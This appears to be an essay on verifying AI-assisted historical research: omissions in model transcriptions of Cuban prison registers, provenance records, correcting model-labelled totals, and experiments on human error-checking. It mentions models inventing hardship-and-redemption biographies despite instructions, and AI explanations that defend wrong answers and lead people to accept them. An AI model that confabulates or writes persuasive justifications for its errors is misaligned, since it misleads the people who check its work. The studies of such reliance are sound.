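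Sanjurjo studies people like Candelario Villafaña, a free Black tobacco grower whom a court sentenced in 1836 to 200 lashes and ten years in Melilla, a Spanish enclave in North Africa. Such people appear mainly in the records of the state that punished them. If a transcription drops a line about one of them, historians may have no other document that would reveal the omission.

The registers fill twelve volumes and tens of thousands of pages. Three of the four researchers work in Glasgow. The fourth, Yaimara Izaguirre, works in Havana and photographed the registers page by page during a humanitarian crisis, with power cuts that last for days. Sanjurjo has spent part of almost every working day for a year reading the pages with an AI model, and finds the model fast and mostly accurate.

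### Verification by design

The team calls its method "verification by design". Each page gets two blind readings, so neither can copy the other's mistakes.

The team also records confidence for each field instead of each entry. A clerk may have written a name clearly but smudged the age beside it. A single score of 90 per cent for the whole entry would hide that the age is little better than a guess.

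One field holds what someone read on the page, and another holds what they inferred from context, with the evidence for it. The page gives a prisoner's age but not his motive, and a model will often supply a confident guess where it should leave a blank. When the team asked models to write prisoners' biographies, the models kept producing stories of hardship, striving and redemption, even after being told not to. The registers more often record reoffending, transfers, fever and release without comment.

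When a value is corrected, the database keeps the earlier versions in order. It stores with each value the model that produced it, the model's version, the date and whether a person has checked it. If the team discovers that one version often confuses 3 with 8, it can find every number that version produced and check those first. People make any decision that would change a record's meaning, in discussion with the colleagues in Havana who know the books best.

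### Entities, activities and agents

A provenance record describes where something came from and what happened to it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records, called PROV, in 2013. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three basic parts. Entities are things, such as a page image or a number in a database. Activities, such as transcribing a page, use some entities and generate others. Agents are the people, organisations or software responsible for the activities. When someone corrects an entity, the result is a new entity in PROV, linked to the old one as a revision.

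In the primer's main example, a blogger called Betty suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. The provenance record shows that an analyst combined a government dataset with a list of regions and then drew the chart. Betty finds nothing wrong with those steps, so she opens the dataset and sees that it has no data for one zip code. The agency issues a revised dataset, the analyst draws a new chart, and the dates in the record show that the faulty chart circulated for about a month.

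The record led Betty to the right file, but nothing in it marked the zip code as missing. To notice that, she had to look at the data and know which zip codes to expect.

### One entry as a provenance record

The entry below is invented for illustration. It is for a man who arrived at the prison in May 1840, and Model A has read it.

| Value | Read or inferred | Confidence | Checked by a person |
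|---|---|---|---|
| Name: José Valdés | Read | High | No |
| Age: 23 | Read | Low | No |
| Legal condition: free | Read | High | No |
| Offence: theft | Read | High | No |
| Outcome: two years' hard labour | Read | High | No |
| Birth year: about 1817 | Inferred from age and date of arrival | Low | No |

In simplified PROV notation, the history of the age looks like this:

```
entity(image-212)
entity(age-1, value = 23)
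activity(reading-1, 3 February 2026)
agent(model-A-version-2)
used(reading-1, image-212)
wasGeneratedBy(age-1, reading-1)
wasAssociatedWith(reading-1, model-A-version-2)
```

The second, blind reading gives the age as 28. The historian follows both values back to image 212, and the researcher in Havana enlarges it, recognises the closed loops of an 8 and enters a correction. The database keeps the first value and adds:

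```
entity(age-2, value = 28)
activity(check-1, 10 February 2026)
agent(researcher-in-Havana)
used(check-1, image-212)
wasGeneratedBy(age-2, check-1)
wasAssociatedWith(check-1, researcher-in-Havana)
wasRevisionOf(age-2, age-1)
```

The correction also affects the birth year, which someone had calculated from the incorrect age. If the record links the birth year to age-1, software can list every value that depends on age-1, and the historian can change 1817 to 1812. Without that link, the wrong birth year could remain beside the corrected age for years.

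### The line that isn't there

Suppose that a note in the margin reads "died of fever, 9 July", and that Model A missed it. Every value in the corrected table would still be right and traceable to the correct page, but a historian using the database would assume that Valdés served his two years.

Sanjurjo reports that the model's typical error is to leave something out, such as a marginal note, a second offence or the brief line recording a prisoner's death. A reader can catch an invented detail by checking it against the page, but will notice an omission only by looking for one.

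The difference arises because the check starts from the values in the database. Suppose a page contains 20 facts, and the database has 18 values for it, 17 correct and one invented. A historian who follows all 18 links will find the invented value, but no link leads to the three facts missing from the database.

A link from the age to the whole page can still help by accident, because the historian may see the note in the margin. Linking to a close-up of the number instead would make the check quicker but leave the note out of view.

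### How Du Bois's name disappeared

Newspaper Navigator, a much larger collection, has the same problem. It consists of pictures and headlines that software extracted from 16.3 million digitised pages of American newspapers. *Compounded Mediation* (Lee 2021) describes the process. Lee trained a model on 3,559 pages, using about 6,700 boxes that volunteers had drawn around pictures and more than 41,000 that Lee added for headlines and advertisements. The model then drew boxes on the full set of newspaper pages and gave each box a confidence score. The software saved any machine-read text inside a box as a description of its contents, and kept a link to the original page.

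Lee followed four printings of one 1910 article through this process. The article announced *The Crisis*, the magazine of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, and carried a photograph of its editor, W.E.B. Du Bois. In two of the printings, the model's box cut off the caption, so no keyword search for Du Bois will find the photograph. His name was also the last line of the headline. Lee writes that the model consistently missed that line, but a table in Lee's article shows the name in one of the four extracted headlines. The model's confidence in the three headlines without the name ranged from 98.7 to 99.7 per cent.

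Those scores measure the model's confidence that it had found a headline, but not whether it had found the whole headline. The field-by-field confidence scores in the Havana database have the same limit. A historian can use them to find an age that the model could barely read, but a line that the model never transcribed has no score.

Links to the original pages don't solve this either, because someone searching for Du Bois won't find the picture with the link. Lee found the gaps by starting with the four newspaper pages and checking what became of their contents.

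Lee's account also covers decisions that shaped the whole collection. The collection contains 3.29 million photographs at a confidence threshold of 50 per cent, but only 1.59 million at 90 per cent, the threshold used for the ready-made downloads. The model works less well on nineteenth-century pages because its training pages came from the First World War. The source collection also has few Black newspapers, partly because of what librarians chose to collect and microfilm decades earlier. A record attached to each value would not reveal such choices, since a newspaper that nobody microfilmed has no values. But four examples can't show how often the model clipped a caption across millions of pages.

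A provenance display can hide the exclusion of records from its source. *Provenance Visualization as an Entry Point to the History and Curation* (Vancisin, Orr and colleagues, 2025) describes work on student records from the University of St Andrews. The team's first display traced each record from the handwritten original to the database. But archivists had left thousands of women out of the official register because they did not consider the women's qualification, the Lady Literate in Arts, a proper degree. The display covered only the records in the register, so it did not show that the women were missing.

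The team added them to a new version and showed it to 12 historians, archivists and computer scientists. Three noticed that only one of the women had a later career marked on the map. Earlier editors had included her in the register and researched her life because she had also started an ordinary degree, but they had not done this for the others. An odd detail like this can lead an attentive reader to a gap, though the study did not measure how often people would find such gaps without help.

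### Checks that start from the source

Asking another model whether anything is missing doesn't work well. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on medical notes that AI systems draft from conversations between doctors and patients. In three earlier audits, omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of the errors in such notes. Fox and colleagues created pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and had AI judges rate both against the transcript. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, eight types of judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

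Rewording the question and taking a vote among judges did not solve the problem. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, because this replaced a vague question about what was missing with a series of specific ones. Even the most sensitive version flagged only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6 per cent of the complete notes.

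People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. But doctors know what a medical note should contain. A historian also knows that every prisoner should have an age, but can't know in advance which entries have a note in the margin.

Handwriting adds another difficulty. The medical judges worked from a written transcript, but a model listing the facts in a prison register has to read them from the image. If it overlooked the margin the first time, it may do so again, so a person or a different model should do the second reading, though even different models sometimes make the same mistake.

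Ordinary software can then line up the two readings and show any passage that appears in only one. It suits this task better than a language model does. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), language models did poorly at identifying what someone had deleted from a text, even when they were given the original, although simple rules could solve the task. Newer models may do better, but this comparison doesn't require them.

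If both readings miss the same line, comparing them won't reveal the gap, so the historian has to check that all the writing on the page is accounted for. Gardella and colleagues shaded the parts of their Uruguayan documents that a model's transcription did not cover, and found text missing from the beginning, middle or end. The model with the median error rate of 1.72 per cent had a mean of 11.17 per cent, which suggests that it did well on most pages and very badly on a few. A missing line, unlike a missing half page, won't make a transcription look suspiciously short. For the prison registers, a team could mark where on the image each value came from and then look at any writing left over. It could also require an entry for every margin, even if only "blank", because an empty database field might mean that nobody looked. Somebody could then check each "blank" against the page.

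To estimate how much is still missing, someone has to read a random sample of entries in full without seeing the transcription. If 12 out of 300 entries lack something, historians can report that about 4 per cent of entries in the database have this problem. Sanjurjo recommends a similar exercise for teaching, in which students compare a document with a machine transcription and look for omissions, misreadings and modernised spellings.

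### A complete record of a wrong reading

Sanjurjo gives no error rates for the Havana project and acknowledges that the models' biases on Hispanic colonial records are "largely unmeasured". The finding about omissions comes from a year of close work with the registers, not a published count, and may not apply to other documents. Only five of the 33 errors that all three models shared in Humphries's test were deletions, but that test used letters and journals, which may have fewer marginal notes for a model to miss.

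A full provenance record does not make a value correct. If both readings had given Valdés's age as 23 and the researcher had agreed after a quick look, the record would show two matching readings and a human check, but the age would still be wrong. The record would make the mistake easier to trace once somebody suspected it. But readers have to act on such information, and researchers who used a tool called PaperTrail trusted a text less but did not edit it more.

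It would also help to record what each human check involved. PROV allows for this with a "plan", the instructions an agent followed. A database could record both "compare each value with the image" and "read the whole entry, including the margins" as "checked", but only someone following the second instruction would be likely to find out that Valdés had died.

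## Machine-labelled texts in economic history: checking a sample and correcting the total

A team could estimate how many database entries lack something by reading a random sample of the Havana registers in full. The same kind of sample can also correct a total. Economic historians need such corrections because they increasingly use language models to label thousands of texts that nobody will read in full. Ferrara (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI*, for example, measures newspaper sentiment around the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882. No single article matters much in such a study. The historian wants a share, a trend or the relationship between two things, and can accept many wrong labels as long as they don't distort the result.

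### How an accurate model gets the total wrong

Suppose a historian has 100,000 letters to a government and wants to know how many complain about taxes. The true number is 10,000. A model finds 90 per cent of these and correctly excludes 95 per cent of the other 90,000 letters. It therefore labels 13,500 letters as tax complaints, of which 9,000 are and 4,500 are not.

The model is right about 94.5 per cent of the letters, but the historian would report a share of 13.5 per cent instead of 10. The two kinds of mistake don't cancel out, because there are nine times as many letters to mistake for complaints as there are complaints to miss. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula:

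measured share = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135

Here θ is the true share, q₁ is the share of true cases that the model finds, and q₀ is the share of other cases that it correctly excludes. The number of letters doesn't appear in the formula, so labelling a million letters would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

Trends can be wrong too. If the true share fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the measured share would fall from 13.5 to 9.25 per cent, so complaints would seem to drop by less than a third when they had halved. The measured share can also change when the true share does not. Suppose the true share stays at 10 per cent, but the model correctly excludes only 90 per cent of the letters that are not complaints from an earlier decade, because their language is less familiar. The measured share would then fall from 18 per cent in that decade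 to 13.5 per cent later.

Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, argue that historians should expect errors of this kind because models learn mainly from recent text. They had a language model rewrite 200 modern texts in the English of earlier periods, then asked a classifier to identify the emotion in each. The classifier did much worse on the more archaic versions. The rewriting may have changed some of the emotions, which would exaggerate the decline, but real historical texts are probably harder to classify than imitations.

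### Correcting the total with a random sample

To correct the total, the historian picks 1,000 letters at random, labels them by hand and compares these labels with the model's:

corrected share = model's share − average of (model's label − human label)

A complaint counts as 1 and any other letter as 0. On average, the sample will contain 45 letters that the model wrongly labelled as complaints and 10 complaints that it missed. The model therefore overcounts complaints by 35 per 1,000 letters, or 3.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the model's estimate of 13.5% gives a corrected share of 10%.

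A real sample won't contain exactly 45 and 10, so the corrected share has a margin of error, here about 1.4 points either way. The historian could also ignore the model and use only the 1,000 hand labels, but the margin would then be about 1.9 points. Matching the corrected estimate's margin without the model would take more than 1,600 hand labels.

This advantage depends on how accurate the model is. If the model correctly excluded only 90 per cent of the other letters, this simple formula would still give the right share on average, but the estimate would be slightly less precise than one based on the hand labels alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that researchers can gain precision by keeping the model's probability for each label, so that a 51 per cent "yes" counts for less than a 99 per cent one.

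A historian who checked only the 13,500 letters that the model labelled as complaints would find that a third of them are not complaints and lower the total to 9,000, but would never see the 1,000 complaints that the model missed. Similarly, checking only the texts on which several models disagree leaves out the mistakes they share. Johansen and colleagues allow historians to check difficult texts more often than easy ones, provided that every text has a known chance of selection, above zero, and the calculation takes those chances into account.

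### The wage gap in Stockholm, 1920

Johansen and colleagues tried the correction on 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers from 1920. An existing dataset lists their names, incomes and sex, but the team set the recorded sex aside and predicted it from first names. They used a deliberately simple classifier, trained on 2,000 people from Danish and Swedish census records of 1880.

The classifier labelled 81 per cent of people correctly. Of those it labelled as women, 97.6 per cent were women, but it labelled about a third of the women as men. In a larger set of 6,243 taxpayers, its labels would have put the share of women at 38 per cent, when the true figure was 55 per cent.

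The team then estimated the gap between women's and men's incomes on a logarithmic scale, where −0.69 would mean that women typically earned half as much as men:

| Information used | Estimated gap | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| True sex of everyone | −0.822 | −0.871 to −0.774 |
| Classifier's labels for everyone | −0.713 | −0.767 to −0.658 |
| True sex of a random 326 people | −0.760 | −0.908 to −0.612 |
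| Classifier's labels, corrected with the 326 | −0.814 | −0.909 to −0.719 |

The classifier's uncorrected labels understated the gap by 13 per cent, because the women labelled as men lowered the average income of the "men". The range around this estimate was narrow but did not include the true figure, so a historian would have been confident in a wrong result. The corrected estimate was close to the true figure, and its range was 36 per cent narrower than the one from the 326 people alone.

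The team used a correction called design-based supervised learning. Each taxpayer had a 10 per cent chance of being checked, so each correction counts ten times. In a simple count of women, with women coded as 1 and men as 0, a checked woman whom the classifier had labelled as a man would receive the value 0 + (1 − 0)/0.1 = 10. Her value accounts for similar mistakes among the unchecked taxpayers, who keep the classifier's labels. The same principle applies to a regression, with more quantities to correct.

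The corrected estimate missed the true gap by only 0.008, which was partly luck. Its standard error was 0.048, so another random sample could easily have missed by 0.05. The team's simulations are better evidence. They used 100,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 observations, with correct labels for about 100 of the observations in each. The 95 per cent range contained the true relationship in 0.05 per cent of the datasets without correction and in about 94 per cent with it.

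### A witch-finder's anger or his critics' sadness?

Johansen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on a harder task than looking up a taxpayer's recorded sex. They drew 200 paragraphs at random from seventeenth-century English books, and both they and the model labelled each one for six emotions and for irony. The model's emotion labels matched theirs 94 per cent of the time on average. But if only six paragraphs in 100 express surprise, a model that never detects surprise will also be 94 per cent accurate. The team therefore also calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of true cases found. A perfect score is 1, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony.

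The team examined two disagreements closely. One was over a paragraph from *The Discovery of Witches*, a 1647 pamphlet by Matthew Hopkins, whose witch-hunt in eastern England contributed to more than 100 executions. GPT-5.5 labelled the paragraph as sad, while the researchers chose anger and fear. The paragraph describes 29 people condemned at once in Essex, and four taken 25 miles to be hanged for sending the Devil "like a Beare" to kill "this Discoverer" in his garden. It then says that courts condemn many poor people for having a teat-like mark on the body, although many people, especially old ones, have natural warts and piles.

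Hopkins wrote the pamphlet as a series of objections to his methods, each followed by his reply. The team's software had split the text at line breaks, so one passage contained the end of his fourth reply and the beginning of the fifth objection. The "Discoverer" is Hopkins, and he cites the hangings as proof of his experience. The concern for poor people with warts comes from the critics he is about to answer. Nothing in the passage suggests that he regretted the deaths.

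The researchers had looked up the pamphlet, but GPT-5.5 had seen only the paragraph, so the model might have done better with the whole text. The context also settles less than the researchers suggest, because it shows who is speaking in each half of the paragraph but not whose feelings the label should record. Sadness is a poor label for Hopkins's own attitude, but a reasonable one if the label should cover any emotion in the paragraph. Historians need to decide on such rules before they start labelling, or the sample will mix the model's mistakes with differences of definition.

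### When the human labels are wrong

The correction moves the total towards the answer that the human labellers would have given, including their mistakes. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated 50,000 items, with two people labelling about a tenth of them. When they treated the majority label as correct, they underestimated a relationship with a true strength of 1 by at least 0.4. In 1,000 runs of each of three scenarios, the 95 per cent range never contained the true value. A second labeller didn't solve the problem because both labellers tended to get the same difficult items wrong.

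The same majority labels estimated the overall share to within one percentage point. The true share was fairly close to half, so the labellers' two kinds of mistake largely cancelled out. A sample good enough to correct a total may therefore not be good enough for a regression.

Chew and Williams corrected the estimates by having an expert rule on between a tenth and a quarter of the checked items. The expert has to see some items on which the labellers agree, because otherwise the labellers' shared mistakes would go unnoticed. But the expert was simulated and always right. For real texts that call for judgment, the researchers define the true label as whatever the expert procedure would decide.

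Historians who doubt that there is a "ground truth" may reject that definition, and with it the corrected total. *Digital Tools, Historical Rules* (Lakomaa and Friedl, 2025) lists compromised source criticism as one of the tensions between language models and historical scholarship. Johansen and colleagues ask historians to do source criticism before any labelling, and to publish it with their labelling rules and a description of the labellers' relevant knowledge. A critic could then relabel the same 1,000 letters under a different rule and recalculate the total. If one historian gets 10 per cent and the other 14, readers can see how much the result depends on interpretation.

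Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a method that needs no hand labels and instead combines three or more imperfect sets of labels, for example from different models. The method assumes that errors in the different sets are independent after accounting for features of the text, such as its difficulty. The three models in Humphries's test often modernised the same spellings, so historians have reason to be cautious about this assumption. With more than three sets of labels, researchers can test whether it is plausible.

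### What a corrected total can support

The historian can trust the corrected total without trusting every label behind it. A third of the letters labelled as complaints are still mislabelled, so anyone who wants to quote one has to read it first. The correction for the whole collection may not be right for a particular decade or town. If only 20 of the 1,000 checked letters come from the 1640s, they give little evidence of how accurately the model labelled letters from that decade.

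The historian can still have good reason to trust the total, because that trust depends on how well the model labelled these particular texts. If the historian switched to a worse model and checked its labels against the sample again, they would find more mistakes and the margin of error would widen.

The method requires a question that a person could answer from the source. Some economic historians measure how innovative a text was by comparing its language with that of huge numbers of earlier and later texts, and nobody can work out the correct value by hand. Johansen and colleagues recommend checking that such a measure correlates with established ones, such as patent citations, and not with irrelevant features, such as writing style. This is weaker evidence, because two correlated measures can both be wrong.

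Tests on modern data show that the corrections can also perform poorly. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared two of them on four datasets in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025). Both corrections came closer to the right answer on average than hand labels alone. But the one used for Stockholm did worse than hand labels at every sample size on one dataset, and the team couldn't work out why. Both became unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels. Johansen and colleagues report that samples of 500 to 3,000 are common.

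In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the results. Even the best models they tried led to wrong conclusions for 31 per cent of the hypotheses. Corrections reduced false discoveries but made researchers more likely to miss real effects, in some cases by 60 percentage points. Using just 100 hand labels and no model kept false discoveries to around 10 per cent.

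Baumann and colleagues also found that, for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. Correction doesn't stop a historian from trying ten prompts, correcting all ten results and publishing the most convenient one. They therefore recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

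## Passages, whole documents or AI explanations: an experiment on catching errors

Correcting a total with a hand-checked sample works only if the checkers notice the model's mistakes. They can work faster if software picks out the relevant passages or a language model explains why its answer is right, but they may also miss more mistakes. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared both kinds of help with giving people the whole document.

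### Checking facts about endangered animals

The team recruited 162 members of the American public through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person checked 15 answers that a language model had extracted from three articles on threatened species in *The Conversation*, where academics write for general readers. The five answers for each article covered where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

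All the model's answers were correct, so the team used a second prompt to produce plausible wrong ones and mixed them in until about 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One article reported that feeding predators had protected the capercaillie, a large grouse, by cutting the rate of attacks on nests from 53 to 22 per cent. The wrong version gave a 35 per cent rise in breeding success and a 70 per cent drop in predator sightings, and readers needed evidence from the article to tell which version was right.

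One group of 54 people could open and search the whole article. Another 54 saw three paragraphs that a standard search formula had chosen for the words they shared with the question and answer. The last 54 saw a language model's explanation of the answer and could not open the article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
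| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The times cover only correct judgments. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Judging by the first two rows alone, the explanations seem worthwhile, because they cut the time almost in half with only a small and uncertain loss of accuracy.

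### How many wrong answers got through

The third row, however, shows that the group with explanations accepted 86.5 per cent of the answers. People who judged perfectly would have accepted about 70 per cent, the share that were right.

The share of wrong answers that each group accepted follows from the table, if exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Let c be the share of correct answers that people accepted, and w the share of wrong ones:

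accepted = 0.7c + 0.3w

correct judgments = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c and leaves:

w = (accepted − correct judgments + 0.3) / 0.6

By this calculation, people with the explanations accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong answers [(0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6]. People with the whole article accepted about 26 per cent, and people with passages about 19 per cent.

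These are estimates, because 30 per cent was the average share of wrong answers. Anyone who judged all 15 answers must have seen a slightly different share, since 30 per cent of 15 is four and a half. The gap doesn't depend on the exact figure. If only 25 per cent of the answers had been wrong, the estimates would be 61 per cent for explanations, 22 per cent for the whole article and 13 per cent for passages. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups directly on the wrong answers, and the people with explanations did significantly worse than either other group.

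Overall accuracy hides this because it counts rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one as equal mistakes. Out of 100 answers, people with passages would make about 17 mistakes, rejecting 11 correct answers and accepting 6 wrong ones. People with explanations would make about 19, rejecting 1 correct answer and accepting 18 wrong ones. For a historian, accepting a wrong answer is worse because they may publish it, whereas rejecting a correct one only means spending some time looking it up again.

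The problem gets worse as models improve. If only 10 per cent of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the group with explanations would have had the highest overall accuracy, at about 92 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the whole-article group and 84 per cent for the passage group. But the people with explanations would still have accepted 60 per cent of the wrong answers.

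The time saved is modest by comparison. At the speeds in the table, a historian checking 1,000 answers would save about two hours by using explanations instead of passages. If 300 of those answers were wrong, the historian would also accept about 120 more wrong answers than with passages.

### Help with finding and help with deciding

Irons and colleagues explain the result with a distinction from research on automation, between software that helps people gather information and software that helps them decide what to do with it. Automating the decision is riskier because people pay less attention to the task and become worse at noticing errors.

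Suppose an answer places the capercaillie study in Canada, when it took place in Scotland. A reader given passages from the article still has to compare them with the answer, and may notice a mention of the Scottish Highlands. If the reader gets an explanation instead, the AI has already made the comparison, and the reader has nothing to test it against.

The trust ratings fit this account. The three groups trusted the explanations, passages or article they were given about equally, with averages between 5.5 and 5.7 out of 7. But the group given explanations put more trust in the AI that had written the answers. The answers were equally reliable in all three groups, so they did not justify the extra trust. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57), although the team notes that the influence could run the other way, since people who had accepted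 most of the answers might have concluded that the AI was good. All three groups were about equally confident in their own judgments, so their confidence did not reflect the fact that people given explanations missed more errors.

The differences between the groups also depended on the kind of answer. All three groups were similarly accurate on the location and the technology, which took only a few words. The other answers were lists or summaries that could draw on several parts of the article. On these, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.08). The team had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the pattern is plausible because three paragraphs may confirm where a study took place and still leave out one of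 the threats to the animal. Similarly, a historian may need only passages to check the date of a petition but the whole document to check a summary of the petitioners' grievances.

### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the answer easier to verify. One example is an AI that answers whether a maze has a way out. If it only answers yes, people have to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the route, they can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding the route.

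Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can be enough to verify one answer but not another. If an AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia giving Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, the reader can see that the answer is right. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The praise is real and makes the explanation plausible, but the answer is wrong because the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

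On this view, an explanation of a single answer doesn't have to describe how the model actually reached it. An accurate description matters more when historians want to check whether a model relies on the right features, as they did with the highlighted digits in the Sphaera tables.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies that tested whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the answer, and people working with the AI did no better. In the five where people could verify the answer, they did do better. The other three were unclear because people also beat the AI when they saw only its answers and confidence scores. The pattern is very tidy, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results had been published.

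Fok and Weld's argument fits the CSIRO experiment well. They point out that a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, a passage that mentions a threat confirms it, but three passages that don't mention it can't show that the article never does. This may explain why people with passages rejected about 16 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 9 per cent for people with the whole article. Irons and colleagues suspect that people tended to reject answers they couldn't fully confirm.

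It is harder to predict which explanations people can check. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the American law school admission test, with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong. People who saw only the answers corrected 27.5 per cent of the wrong ones and accepted 62.5 per cent of the right ones. With explanations from ChatGPT-5, the figures were 47.5 and 89.2 per cent. A logic question contains everything needed to solve it, so readers could compare each step of the explanation with the question. This result supports Fok and Weld's principle, but they had classed the written explanations used in an earlier study of logical reasoning as impossible to verify.

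Explanations did not have the same benefit when Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles. People given written explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate among the groups with AI help, although the differences between groups could be due to chance.

### Showing the evidence as well

The CSIRO experiment put AI explanations at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the team prompted the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and the team kept those objections. Second, participants had read that "a different AI" would check the answer and say whether it was correct, so they had reason to mistake a defence for an independent opinion. The same small model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote both the answers and the explanations. Because the group given explanations could not open the article, the experiment can't show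 what happens when people see an explanation and the evidence together.

An earlier experiment suggests that the prompt was only part of the problem. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether claims were true and why, without telling it which side to take. They then had 80 people, in five groups, judge 20 claims each. People with ChatGPT's explanations were right 74 per cent of the time, people with passages from Wikipedia 73 per cent, and people with neither 59 per cent. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people with explanations were right only 35 per cent of the time, while people with passages were right 54 per cent of the time. Today's models would get fewer of these claims wrong, but that wouldn't help people notice the remaining mistakes.

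Another group saw both the passages and the explanation. They followed wrong explanations less often than people who saw only the explanation, but were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the passages.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found less reason to worry about explanations when people could easily check the evidence. The study asked 208 people whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it had judged wrongly. Everyone could open two pieces of evidence with a click. People who also saw an explanation of the verdict accepted 39.5 per cent of the wrong verdicts, and people without one accepted 35.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding sources made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers.

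However, the explanations made people read less. Without an explanation of the verdict, 83 per cent of Warren and colleagues' participants opened all the evidence, but only 57 per cent did so with one. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, between 10 and 28 per cent of people clicked on them.

Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the evidence, and replaced participants who had hardly opened it for two or more of the three articles. This was sensible for comparing types of evidence, but it means the results describe people who looked at the evidence. A historian who is tired after checking hundreds of database entries may not look. In *PaperTrail* (2026), researchers who had evidence beside a text edited the text no more than before.

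Sometimes people have no way to check an answer. To study this situation, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The published scores imply the following rates of acceptance:

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
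|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An explanation defending it | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Only seeing arguments on both sides led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. This result is tentative because each group had 25 people. Overall accuracy again fails to show the difference between conditions, since people who saw the model's full reasoning and people who saw both sides each scored 60.4 per cent in the table.

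### Would experts catch more?

The CSIRO participants were not professional researchers and had no stake in the dataset beyond taking part. Historians usually know the subject and have to answer for the result, but they also work with harder documents than short popular articles, so it isn't obvious whether they would catch more errors or fewer.

Experiments with doctors give mixed evidence. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Radiologists who received GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7 points more often than those who received the diagnosis alone. Radiologists given the reasoning followed about 30 per cent of the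 wrong diagnoses, compared with 25 to 31 per cent among those without it. Unlike the CSIRO participants, these radiologists, who had the scans and the training to read them, did not accept more wrong answers because of an explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped doctors identify its errors, but those figures don't show that it worked better than giving the diagnosis alone. Part of the benefit came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it didn't. Among cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

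A third format listed five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. Radiologists shown this list followed the model's first choice in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. The team suggests that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. Listing alternatives therefore differs from arguing against the leading answer, which had helped the students with their exam problems.

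Experience offers some protection against incorrect AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, reports that experts were less likely to follow it. But another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

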